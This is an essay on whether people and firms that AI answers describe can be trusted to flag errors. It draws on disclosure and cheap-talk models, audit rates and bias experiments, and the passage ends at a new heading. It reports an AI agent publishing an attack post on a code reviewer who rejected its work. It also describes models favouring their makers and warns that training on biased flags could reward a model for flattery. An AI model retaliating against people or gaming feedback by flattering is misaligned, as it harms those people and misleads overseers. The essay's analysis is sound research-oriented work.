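# Using interested parties as evaluators of what AI systems say about them

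## What the subject of an AI output knows and what it stands to gain

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about particular people, firms and publications, and some of what they state is false. An outsider has to search for records to check such an answer, while the subject can often spot an error immediately. The subject is the person, organisation or group that a statement is about or, if the statement describes a work, the work's author. Subjects have privileged knowledge, meaning they know things about themselves and their work that outsiders cannot easily find out. But nearly every subject is also an interested party, because they stand to gain or lose from the verdict. This gives them a conflict of interest, since their stake could sway a judgement that should rest on the evidence. Anyone who audits or trains AI systems has to decide how much of the checking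 to leave to subjects.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about Corrie Instruments, a fictional maker of laboratory scales. The answer gives the founding year as 2011, though the company register lists 2009. It attributes to Corrie's chief executive a remark that a competitor's sales director made at a trade fair. It mentions that a regulator fined the firm in 2022 but omits that a court cancelled the fine a year later. It ends by calling Corrie's customer service among the worst in the industry.

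Records can settle both the date and the quotation. Corrie's staff will spot both errors in seconds and can point to the proof, so nobody has to take their word. Their stake can still affect which errors they mention. If the answer had put the founding in 1989, giving the firm twenty extra years of experience, they might have let it stand.

The harsh line about customer service is a matter of judgement, which records alone can't settle. So are questions of emphasis, omission, tone and quality. Corrie knows its own complaint figures, which are relevant, but anyone could predict its opinion of the line. The missing court ruling involves both fact and judgement. The court cancelled the fine, a fact an outsider could easily miss, but whether a short answer should mention it is a judgement. Corrie will certainly ask for the ruling to be included. It is less likely to ask for the 2024 product recall,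 which the answer also left out.

### Where fact ends and judgement begins

In February 2026, an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who reviews code for the Python plotting library matplotlib and had rejected the agent's code. The technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh objected that the story's quotations from his blog "were not written by me, never existed". His objection could be checked against the blog itself, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

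The agent's post was harder to answer. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* recounts. Shambaugh could add facts few outsiders knew. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. A reader can accept these facts and still think "gatekeeping" is the right word. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

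UK data protection law makes a similar distinction between fact and opinion. Guidance from the regulator, the ICO, quotes the statutory definition of "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A recorded opinion is not inaccurate just because the person it concerns disagrees with it, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion. In one of the ICO's examples, an employee wins an unfair dismissal case, gets the job back and demands that the employer delete every reference to misconduct. The employer should keep the record of the dismissal, because it did happen, and add the tribunal's decision. Corrie's fine should be treated the same way. Under the guidance, the record should also show if an opinion turns out to rest on wrong data. If the assistant based its view of Corrie's service on reviews of another firm, Corrie has a factual complaint about that opinion.

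Accurate sentences can also mislead through their arrangement. Stone King's *When an accurate article can still result in unfair processing* summarises a 2026 case in which a newspaper printed a man's photograph directly under a headline about somebody else's alleged misconduct. The article's text made clear that the allegations were about someone else, but the Court of Appeal treated fairness as a separate requirement from accuracy. The subject of an AI output is well placed to notice a misleading arrangement, but is also prone to seeing one where none exists.

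The complainant is probably the wrong party to sort a complaint into fact or judgement. *Fact-opinion differentiation* analyses a 2019 survey in which Americans labelled twelve political claims as statements of fact or of opinion; 45.7% of them did no better than chance. Strong partisans tended to see their own side as holding the facts and the other side as holding opinions. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair let respondents say whether they agreed with a claim before asking them to classify it. From four experiments in the United States and Israel, they concluded that insincere answers, given to send a partisan message, inflate the gap between the camps by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Accuracy did not improve when the gap shrank. Neither study asked people about statements on themselves, so applying their findings to Corrie is an inference,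 but a firm that files a complaint has at least as much reason to send a message as a survey respondent does.

### Kinds of subject

Private persons know their own lives better than anyone but often have little published record to point to, so their objections are hard for others to check. Public figures and companies have more of a record and more reputation at stake. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom a chatbot allegedly placed at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and another by Wolf River Electric, a solar firm, over an AI statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. People named in newspaper stories, whom researchers have surveyed about errors, can fall into any of these groups. Publishers know exactly what they printed, but they also compete with AI assistants for readers, which is relevant when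 interpreting the grades broadcasters have given assistants' answers about the news. No single member of a social group holds all the group's knowledge, and those who speak for it may have stakes of their own.

Authors are often the interested party, because AI summaries of research papers are now common. In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, began showing AI summaries in its digital library ahead of the authors' abstracts, then reversed the order after protests. Nelson (2026), a member of the library's board, writes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* that only the author can detect some errors in a summary. Nelson adds that authors who know a machine wrote the text will fault its phrasing and structure even when they find nothing substantive wrong. The evidence is anecdotal, mostly reactions on social media, but it fits Corrie's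 position, in which the person best able to catch an error is also likely to complain when there is none. Valid complaints can also go unanswered. Times Higher Education's *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected* mentions a bushfire researcher who reported mistakes in a summary and never heard back from the journal.

AI developers are an unusual case because their own models produce the statements about them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 question templates to ask 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models grade how favourable the replies were. Their statistical model adjusts for how bad each story is and how mild each model is in general. It then measures partiality on a scale from 0, meaning no special treatment, to 1, meaning total favour to the maker and none to anyone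 else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, and none when models graded replies about their own makers.

Results from other tests are less uniform. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post about artificial general intelligence and estimated the chance that language models would achieve it by 2035. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. This doesn't contradict Finke and Casper, because a forecast is different from a scandal. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever company matched the identity researchers had assigned them, even a fictitious one, which may be one source of the bias. Finke and Casper's data cannot show whether any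 developer intended the result.

### Four tasks

"Evaluating" an AI output can mean at least four jobs, and they ask different things of whoever does them.

1. Finding errors. The subject reports that a particular statement is wrong; such a report is a flag. A mistaken flag costs someone the time to check it.
2. Deciding whether a flag is right. Whoever does this is the adjudicator, who needs evidence from somewhere other than the complainant.
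3. Estimating an error rate. Here the errors that nobody flagged count as much as the flags that were mistaken.
4. Supplying ratings for training. Developers collect human feedback, people's ratings of AI answers, to test or train a model. Any slant in the ratings can pass into answers on other topics.

The subject of an AI output can easily end up both reporting a problem with it and supplying much of the evidence. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how the company handles requests from people who want information about themselves kept out of answers. Its reviewers weigh accuracy, missing context and the public interest, among other factors. To judge accuracy, they rely on the information submitted with the request because they "cannot independently investigate disputed facts".

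### A thousand statements about one firm

An example with invented numbers shows how much the four jobs differ. An assistant makes 1,000 statements about Corrie, 100 of them false, and the firm's staff review all 1,000.

| Statements | Number | Flagged by Corrie |
|---|---|---|
| False, unflattering | 50 | 45 |
| False, flattering | 50 | 10 |
| True, unflattering | 300 | 60 |
| True, flattering or neutral | 600 | 0 |

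That makes 115 flags, 55 of them right. Precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, is 55 out of 115, or 48%. Recall, the share of real errors that Corrie flags, is 55 out of 100, or 55%. That averages a recall of 90% for unflattering errors and 20% for flattering ones. Of the 45 errors that Corrie doesn't flag, 40 are flattering.

Corrie is useful for finding errors. Of the 115 statements it flagged, 55 were false, whereas a random sample of 115 would be expected to contain 11 or 12 false ones. But its flag rate is useless as an estimate of the error rate. The flag rate of 11.5% is close to the true error rate of 10% only because the 60 mistaken flags happen to nearly offset the 45 missed errors. In general, the flag rate equals the error rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so the two rates match only when precision and recall are equal. With the assistant's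 accuracy unchanged, Corrie's flag rate would have been 7% if it had objected to 15 unflattering truths instead of 60, and 21.5% if it had objected to 160.

Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report* has this problem. It covers 1,704 brands whose employees marked AI statements about their own organisation as correct or incorrect. By late July 2026 they had marked 3,005 of 32,556 statements as incorrect, and Searchable presents the resulting 9.2% as the share of facts that AI gets wrong. That figure measures only how often employees flagged statements, and the report describes no independent check of the marks, so the real error rate could be higher or lower. Employees rejected 13.5% of statements about pricing, 6.9% of those about history and founding, and 3.4% of those about awards and certifications. Searchable attributes the differences to AI systems falling behind on facts that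 change often, which is plausible for prices. But firms also have the least reason to dispute statements about awards, and the flags alone cannot separate the two explanations. Searchable also has a stake in the size of the number because it sells a service for tracking and correcting such statements. Medical researchers treat that kind of stake as a reason for disclosure, and *STARD 2015*, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, lists funding sources among the items to report.

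Calculating an error rate from Searchable's flags would require a reference standard, an independent answer to score the employees' verdicts against. The term comes from the same medical studies that call recall "sensitivity". *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that these studies compare a test's results with a reference standard. The standard is usually a stand-in for the truth. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that doctors can seldom establish with complete certainty whether a patient has a disease, so a study shows only how well the test agrees with the standard.

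For statements about firms, the stand-in may not be independent of the firm. Searchable advises brands to give the same details on every site and directory and to fill in their own entry on Wikidata, an open database that anyone can edit. This is sensible if the details are true, but a checker who looks up Corrie's founding year there may be reading Corrie's own claim. Repetition by several AI systems does not confirm a claim either. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published one blog post of invented facts, which ChatGPT and Google's AI systems then repeated as true. Court files and archived recordings are safer because the subject did not write them.

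If the assistant's developer skips adjudication and deletes everything Corrie flagged, 885 statements remain, 45 of them false. The error rate drops from 10% to 5.1%, which would look like a success on a dashboard. But the deletion also removes 60 true statements, a fifth of the true, unflattering statements the assistant made about Corrie. Among the remaining errors, those that favour the firm outnumber those that hurt it by eight to one, whereas before the deletion they were evenly split.

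A perfect adjudicator would save the 60 true statements but miss the 40 flattering errors, because nobody flagged them. To find those errors, someone has to check the statements Corrie was happy with. An outsider who checked a random 200 of the original 1,000 statements against good records should find about 20 errors, roughly half of them flattering, and could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take four points.

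Training on the raw flags may do more lasting damage than deletion. In these numbers, false statements are about eight times as likely to be flagged as true ones, so the flags carry information about truth. But unflattering statements are about twenty times as likely to be flagged as other statements. A model can detect tone from the wording alone, whereas it has to recall or look up the year Corrie was founded. A model trained on these flags could therefore get much of its reward just by describing Corrie more favorably.

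## Theory: when the word of an interested party can be relied on

In the invented example, Corrie's staff objected to 60 true statements and let 40 flattering errors pass. Economists have modelled both temptations since the early 1980s. In their models, a decision-maker relies on people who know more and want a particular decision. How much the decision-maker can learn depends mainly on whether those people can prove their claims and how much they lose by lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) sorts most earlier work into two approaches. In one, people can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, they lose nothing by lying and nobody can verify their claims.

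### Facts the subject can prove

Milgrom and Roberts took the first approach in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, a seller knows the quality of a product and a buyer decides how much to buy. The seller may be as vague as it likes, but every claim has to be true. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) motivates this rule with a truth-in-advertising law that punishes false claims harshly. Under such a law, a seller can print "not more than 30% fat" on a product with 10% or 30% fat. A sceptical buyer reads the label as "exactly 30%".

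Corrie's customer service illustrates why this reading leads the firm to reveal the truth. Suppose the firm has an audited record of the share of complaints it settles within a week. To an outsider, that share is equally likely to be 90%, 70%, 50% or 30%. An outsider who hears nothing might start by assuming the average, 60%.

1. At 90% or 70%, Corrie does better by showing the record than by letting the outsider assume 60%, so it shows the record.
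2. The outsider can work this out. Silence now points to 50% or 30%, an average of 40%.
3. At 50%, Corrie would rather show the record than pass for 40%.
4. That leaves only a firm at 30% with a reason to keep quiet, and its silence gives it away.

Vague claims unravel the same way. "At least 50%" would be true of three of the four possible firms, but the better two would have given their own figures, so the outsider takes it to mean 50%. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even with only one seller, however self-interested, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer decides exactly as a fully informed buyer would.

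The result has demanding assumptions. The seller must be unable to lie, and proof must cost it almost nothing. The buyer must know that the seller has the information and which way the seller wants to push the decision, since otherwise the buyer has no "worst case" to assume.

That last assumption is fragile. Suppose half of all firms never measured how fast they settle complaints and cannot prove that they didn't. These firms average 60%, like the rest. The outsider's estimate for a silent firm then settles at about 53%, so a firm with a record of 50% or 30% can hide among those with no record.

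Some people know the truth but can't document it. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), several papers found that unravelling breaks down if some informed people have no claim they can make that would set them apart regardless of what the listener believes. A private person with a blameless past and no paperwork is in this position. The paper itself gives conditions under which people still reveal everything they have learned. But in its model, they start out as ignorant as the listener and choose whether to investigate, whereas the subject of an AI statement usually knows the facts already.

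### Two parties who want opposite things

Some decision-makers are naive rather than sceptical, and believe what an interested party proves without asking what it left out. Corrie could show such a person the ruling that cancelled its 2022 fine and not mention the 2024 recall.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a second party can make up for the naive reader's lack of scepticism if its interests are sufficiently opposed to the first's. Suppose Corrie and a competitor both know all the facts and can prove them. If the reader, having heard them both, views Corrie more favourably than the facts justify, the competitor gains by proving the facts left out, and the reader's view changes. Corrie has the same incentive if the view is too harsh, so only the view that the full facts support can last.

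This argument requires that for every wrong conclusion, somebody prefers the right one and can prove it. The number of parties doesn't matter much, because ten makers of laboratory scales who all want their industry to look reliable will leave out the same things.

Later papers relaxed the need for proof. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) model several interested parties who speak in turn to a decision-maker who knows little about their preferences or how they will behave. If the decision-maker knows at least that the parties' preferences conflict, correct conclusions require surprisingly little proof. This is partly because a party who opposes a false claim only has to refute it, which is often easier than proving the whole truth.

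*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, hearing them gives strictly better decisions, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one side or the other. If Corrie would normally hold the document that settles a point and does not produce it, the arbitrator can conclude more from that than an investigator could from failing to find the document.

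When parties can lie but lose something by doing so, adding an opposing party can help or hurt the listener. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study sources that lose more the further their report is from the truth. A second source with the opposite bias restrains the first but also distorts the facts itself. Because these games have many equilibria, Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to choose among them whether there is one source or two. Under that rule, the listener does better with two sources if they are mirror images of each other, and more generally if the second loses enough by lying. But a sufficiently sceptical listener can get almost full information from a single source and may be better off without the second.

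In the two-source equilibrium from Vaccari's *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), both sources tell the truth when the facts fall clearly on one side of the listener's decision threshold, and both sometimes misreport when the facts are close to it. If that pattern holds for disputes about a firm, the parties will be least reliable in borderline cases, where an adjudicator most needs help.

### Claims nobody can check

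Corrie may answer the harsh line about its customer service by insisting that the service is good. Nobody can check that, and the firm loses nothing by exaggerating. Economists call this situation cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that the better-informed party will, in effect, reveal only which of several bands the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the talk can be.

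In a standard example, the true quality of Corrie's service is a number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. The developer wants the assistant to describe it accurately, while Corrie wants a description 10 points better than the truth. Asking Corrie for a precise number won't work, because Corrie would add 10, the developer would learn to subtract 10, Corrie would then add 20, and so on until the number meant nothing.

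The developer can still rely on two words, though, if firms use "poor" for anything below 30 and "good" for anything above. The developer assumes the middle of each range, which is 15 for "poor" and 65 for "good". A firm at exactly 30 would like the developer to assume 40. Both 15 and 65 are 25 points away from that, so the firm doesn't care which word it uses. Firms below 30 prefer "poor" because "good" would make the developer assume a number too far above the one they want. Firms above 30 prefer "good".

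If the bias is b points, the maximum number of bands is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 100. Each band is 4b points wider than the one below it. The last column of the table shows the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight.

| How much Corrie wants to exceed the truth | Most bands possible | Developer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 8 points |
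| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 (no information) | 29 points |

At 25 points the developer learns nothing by asking. The bands widen towards the top, so the firm's praise of itself is vaguer than its admissions. In the 10-point case, "good" covers 70 points of the scale and "poor" covers 30.

### How often to check a flag

Most flags fall between these two approaches. Corrie can file a false one, but the adjudicator can check it and make Corrie pay if it was false. Write g for what Corrie gains when the adjudicator accepts a false flag, and L for what Corrie loses when caught. The adjudicator checks each flag with probability p, accepts the ones it doesn't check, and always recognises a false flag when it does check. On average, a false flag then brings Corrie

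(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative when pL is greater than (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

p > g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 4, the adjudicator has to check more than 20% of flags. At 25%, the adjudicator would check about 29 of Corrie's 115 flags.

If a false flag carries no penalty when caught, L is zero and the threshold is 100%, so a complaint form without consequences deters nobody unless someone checks every entry. The threshold also rises with the gain. Getting a recall struck from the answer may benefit Corrie ten times as much as getting a date changed, and with g = 10 and the same penalty the threshold rises to 71%. An adjudicator should therefore check flags on damaging statements far more often than flags on dates.

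Checks are rarely perfect. If they expose only half of all false flags, the adjudicator has to double the checking rate, from 20% to 40%. If they expose fewer than one in five, no rate is high enough at these stakes. Checks can also mistake true flags for false ones, which hurts honest complainants. At the minimum checking rate, an adjudicator who wrongly penalises a tenth of the true flags it checks cuts the expected gain from an honest flag by a tenth. A company might accept that, but a private person facing a large penalty might decide not to complain.

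Deterrence also doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. Some of Corrie's 60 mistaken flags may come from staff who believe the statements are wrong, and a penalty gives them no reason to hold back. Deterrence doesn't reveal the 40 flattering errors either. The adjudicator could apply the formula to statements Corrie didn't flag, checking a share of them and penalizing Corrie for errors it must have noticed. But that would require proof that somebody at Corrie had read the statement and knew it was wrong, which is hard to get.

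*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives a checking rate for a different problem, laziness. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, whereas glancing at its length and grammar takes almost none. A common remedy is to reward graders for agreeing with each other, but they can agree just as well by judging only length and grammar. The paper proves that no such scheme can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone, unless its designer knows in advance how the graders' impressions are distributed.

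In their simpler alternative, a teacher marks a random share of the essays. Graders earn more for matching the teacher's mark on those essays and get a flat reward on the rest. The minimum share equals the effort of careful grading, measured in the same units as the reward, divided by the extra reward a careful grader can expect on a checked essay. If the effort is 1 and the expected extra reward is 5, the teacher has to mark 20% of the essays. Replacing the flat reward with one for agreement among graders did not reduce the number of checks needed in any of the existing schemes they examined.

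Gao and colleagues' graders have no stake in an essay's grade, so the result doesn't directly cover conflicts of interest. But the warning about agreement probably applies more strongly when graders do have a stake. If five Corrie employees all mark the recall as an error, they may agree only because they share an employer.

### Asking an owner to rank its own items

Weijie Su's Isotonic Mechanism corrects noisy outside scores with the help of the person who owns the things scored, and it doesn't require proof or penalties. The main example in Su (2022), *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, is a researcher who submits several papers to one conference and ranks them from best to worst before seeing any reviews. Once the reviewers' scores come in, the method adjusts them to fit the ranking while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

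Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give an example with four papers that reviewers scored 8, 7, 4 and 3. Their author ranks the first paper highest, then the third, the second and the fourth. The scores conflict with this ranking in one place, because the third paper has a 4 and the second a 7. The smallest change that removes the conflict is to give both their average:

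(8, 7, 4, 3) becomes (8, 5.5, 5.5, 3).

The squared changes add up to 4.5. Swapping the two scores would also satisfy the ranking, but the squared changes would then add up to 18. The scores still total 22. This method never changes the total, so an author can move points between papers but cannot raise the sum.

Su's theorem is that the author maximises their expected payoff by giving the true ranking, under three assumptions:

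- The author knows the true order of the papers. Exact quality scores aren't necessary.
- The reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, so that no paper is more likely than another to get a lucky score.
- The author's payoff is the sum of the values of the adjusted scores, using the same value function for every paper, and that function is convex. This means each additional point is worth at least as much as the one before.

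Su defends the third assumption by arguing that an oral presentation attracts only slightly more attention than a poster, whereas a best paper award can greatly change how a paper is received.

Convexity matters because a false ranking tends to average scores that should differ. Suppose the papers' true qualities are 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the reviewers score them exactly right. If the value of a score to the author is its square, an honest ranking is worth 64 + 49 + 16 + 9 = 138. The false ranking above is worth only 133.5, because it averages the 7 and the 4 to 5.5 each.

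The same lie can help an author who cares only about how many papers are accepted. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 5, the honest ranking gets two papers in and the false one gets three. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Rejoinder*, but add that conferences seldom decide by such a cut-off alone. They also concede that a senior researcher might favour papers by graduating students, and that authors could learn to game the method over several years. For now they recommend low-stakes uses, such as showing conference organisers which reviews deserve a second look.

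Su also proved that honesty is optimal for every convex value function only if the question consists of comparisons between the owner's items. An owner asked for exact grades has an incentive to inflate them. If the owner has only one item, no informative question can guarantee that honesty is optimal. The owner doesn't need to give a complete ranking, however. Honesty is also optimal when the owner is asked to sort the items into a top tenth, a next tenth and so on.

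### Applying the models to flags on AI statements

None of these papers deals with what AI systems say about people or firms, so applying them to flags is a matter of inference.

The disclosure model fits the case of Corrie's founding year well. The firm wants the date corrected and has the register entry, and the developer can ignore flags that arrive without a document. This rule is reasonable for companies, which keep records, but it can be cruel to private individuals. If an assistant wrongly says that someone was at a riot, that person may have no evidence that they stayed at home, and a sceptical developer would count the lack of evidence against them.

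Reading silence as bad news is harder to justify. An assistant words its answers differently for different users, and Corrie never sees most of them. If Corrie doesn't correct an answer that says it was founded in 1989, perhaps nobody there has read that answer. A developer could change this by sending the firm a list of statements, asking for documents that confirm or correct each one, and dropping any flattering claim that the firm leaves unconfirmed. Corrie would then have nothing to gain from keeping quiet about the 1989 date. The developer would also drop some true praise, but the firm could prevent that by sending the documents.

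Opposed parties can help with public facts. A competitor would gladly send in the recall notice, but it doesn't have Corrie's complaint figures. Milgrom and Roberts's argument holds only if someone on each side has the proof, so a rival will help least on points where the subject has privileged knowledge. Many subjects also have no organised opponent.

On matters of judgement, the developer would do better to ask Corrie for the facts behind its opinion than for the opinion itself. The complaint figures can be checked, so the developer doesn't have to take Corrie's word for them. Someone else should then decide whether those figures make the service "among the worst".

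The Isotonic Mechanism fits flags badly, although it looks like the most attractive method to borrow because it asks so little of the developer. A flag concerns one statement, and Su's method needs comparisons. Asking Corrie to rank statements about itself by accuracy would supply them, but Corrie cares which statement gets which score. Suppose outside checkers give the true statement about the recall 8 out of 10 for accuracy and the false founding year of 1989 a 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, but a reversed one changes both to 6. Corrie benefits from both changes, because the damaging truth loses points and the flattering error gains them. Su extends the theorem to owners who value points differently on different items, but only if they value points more on the better items, and Corrie's preferences are the reverse.

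A researcher ranking AI summaries of their own papers comes closer to meeting the assumptions. The researcher knows which summaries are faithful and may have no reason to favour one paper over another. If the benefit of exposing a bad summary grows steadily as its score falls, the theorem still applies, because Su's proof covers any convex value function, including one that rewards low scores. The theorem would again not apply if there were a fixed cut-off. Suppose a publisher withdraws every summary that scores below 5, the accurate scores are 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the researcher dislikes AI summaries on principle. If the researcher ranks the second summary last, the scores of 7, 4 and 3 are averaged to 4.67 each, and the publisher withdraws three summaries instead of two.

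Even an honest ranking wouldn't show the publisher how accurate its summaries are overall. The method never changes the total, so if the outside checkers rate all four summaries too generously, the average stays too high.

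## Psychology experiments on how a stake changes judgement

The economic models mostly assume that interested parties know the truth and choose how much of it to report. Psychologists have studied whether a stake also changes what people believe. If it does, even Corrie's sincere mistakes will tend to favour the firm.

### Learning one's side before reading the evidence

Outside the laboratory, people with a stake usually differ from everyone else in other ways too, so researchers hand out the stake at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure:

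1. Each participant guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. Each also named a settlement that a neutral third party would call fair.
2. The pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.
3. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

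Some participants learned their side before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often, although everyone had read the same pages. In a later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. On this account, someone who reads the file as a plaintiff gives more weight to whatever helps the plaintiff.

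The 1995 result looks weaker after Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. The paper's Bayesian analysis, which weighs the original finding against no effect, favours no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success. That seems generous for settlement rates, though they also found that a self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect they did see.

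Being assigned a side in a legal case can affect people's judgement of who will win. Spamann (2020) analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court (*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*). The instructor assigned the roles and then asked the students who would win, in most semesters within 40 minutes. Over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. Students who had played judges fell in between.

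Practising lawyers also misjudge their own cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked 481 American attorneys how likely they were to reach a minimum goal in a case set for trial, then compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The attorneys were overconfident overall. But lawyers have some choice over which side to work for, so this study can't isolate the effect of the role the way Spamann's can.

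### Sincere bias and deliberate misreporting

A person with a stake may misreport deliberately, saying something they don't believe, or may have a sincere bias because the stake has changed what they believe. The two can produce identical flags. One way to tell them apart is to ask for a private answer and pay for accuracy, because someone who was only pretending should then say what they believe.

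Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied 112 people who negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information. After giving public advice, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked them to be impartial and paid $3 for a figure within $3 million of an expert panel's. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million. The buyers' agents gave an average valuation of $9.8 million, and the sellers' agents $17.6 million.

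Some agents earned more if their side got a better price, while others received a flat $9, but this made no detectable difference to the private valuations. Agents on the flat fee still favoured their side, even though they had nothing to gain by it. In a further experiment, also with 112 people, the buyers and sellers themselves gave private valuations and could earn money for accuracy. Buyers' valuations averaged $11.0 million and sellers' averaged $18.4 million, a gap at least as wide as the one between the valuations they had announced publicly.

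These results point to sincere bias, though the three-dollar reward was small. The participants had also taken a public position first, and some may have stuck to it to stay consistent. That effect would still matter for Corrie, whose staff have probably spent years defending the firm to customers.

Moore and his co-authors also asked 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers, to judge five deliberately difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined that the firm had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but no auditor's job depended on the answer. In an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often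 without their noticing.

The same set of answers can contain both kinds of bias. In Graham and Yair's survey experiments, insincere answers accounted for some of the gap between political camps, but a gap remained without them.

The difference matters for penalties. Take the earlier example, in which an accepted flag is worth 1 to Corrie and a rejected one costs it 4. A liar who knows that the adjudicator will check every flag expects to lose 4 and keeps quiet. An employee who is wrong but 90% sure of being right expects

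0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

and files the flag. The prospect of a certain check deters only people who are less than 80% sure. Overconfidence of this kind is common. In the second negotiation experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% of the valuations were.

### Warnings, payments and disclosure

Warnings have a poor record as a remedy, though they seem the easiest one to try. Spamann showed half the students in two semesters a message asking them to step back from advocacy and answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a case of university cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still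 leaned towards the side they had been given.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that telling participants in the Texas lawsuit experiment about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Participants expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think themselves immune.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case did help negotiators. The same paper describes 49 pairs of business students who negotiated the lawsuit, 23 of the pairs after making such a list.

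| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The sample is too small to support the conclusion by Babcock and her co-authors that the students who made a list showed no self-serving bias. The standard error of the $4,676 gap is about $6,100, so the true gap could be zero or more than $15,000. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some students may have adjusted their guesses to match.

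Still, a complaint form could easily use this idea. It could include a box where Corrie must give the best evidence that a statement is true before disputing it. An employee who has to look up the 2024 recall notice may decide not to report the recall as an error. A deliberate liar would write weak evidence in the box and dispute the statement anyway.

The company-sale experiments don't show whether paying for accuracy reduces bias. Every agent could earn $3 for accuracy and the bias persisted, but there was no group without the offer for comparison. Larger sums might have more effect. Payment can get people to report what they believe and perhaps to work harder, but people who already feel impartial won't see a bias to correct.

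Disclosure leaves readers to guess how much to correct for a stake. Even the agents couldn't estimate how much their role had influenced them, though they admitted that it had. In the first of the two experiments, sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Correcting for exactly those amounts would have cut the $7.8 million gap between the two groups to about $6.7 million. Cain, whose dissertation examines disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest, emphasises its "many shortcomings". A label reading "flagged by an employee of the firm" is still worth having because it gives the adjudicator a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but the adjudicator can't learn from it how far to discount the flag.

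### Opposed viewers of the same news

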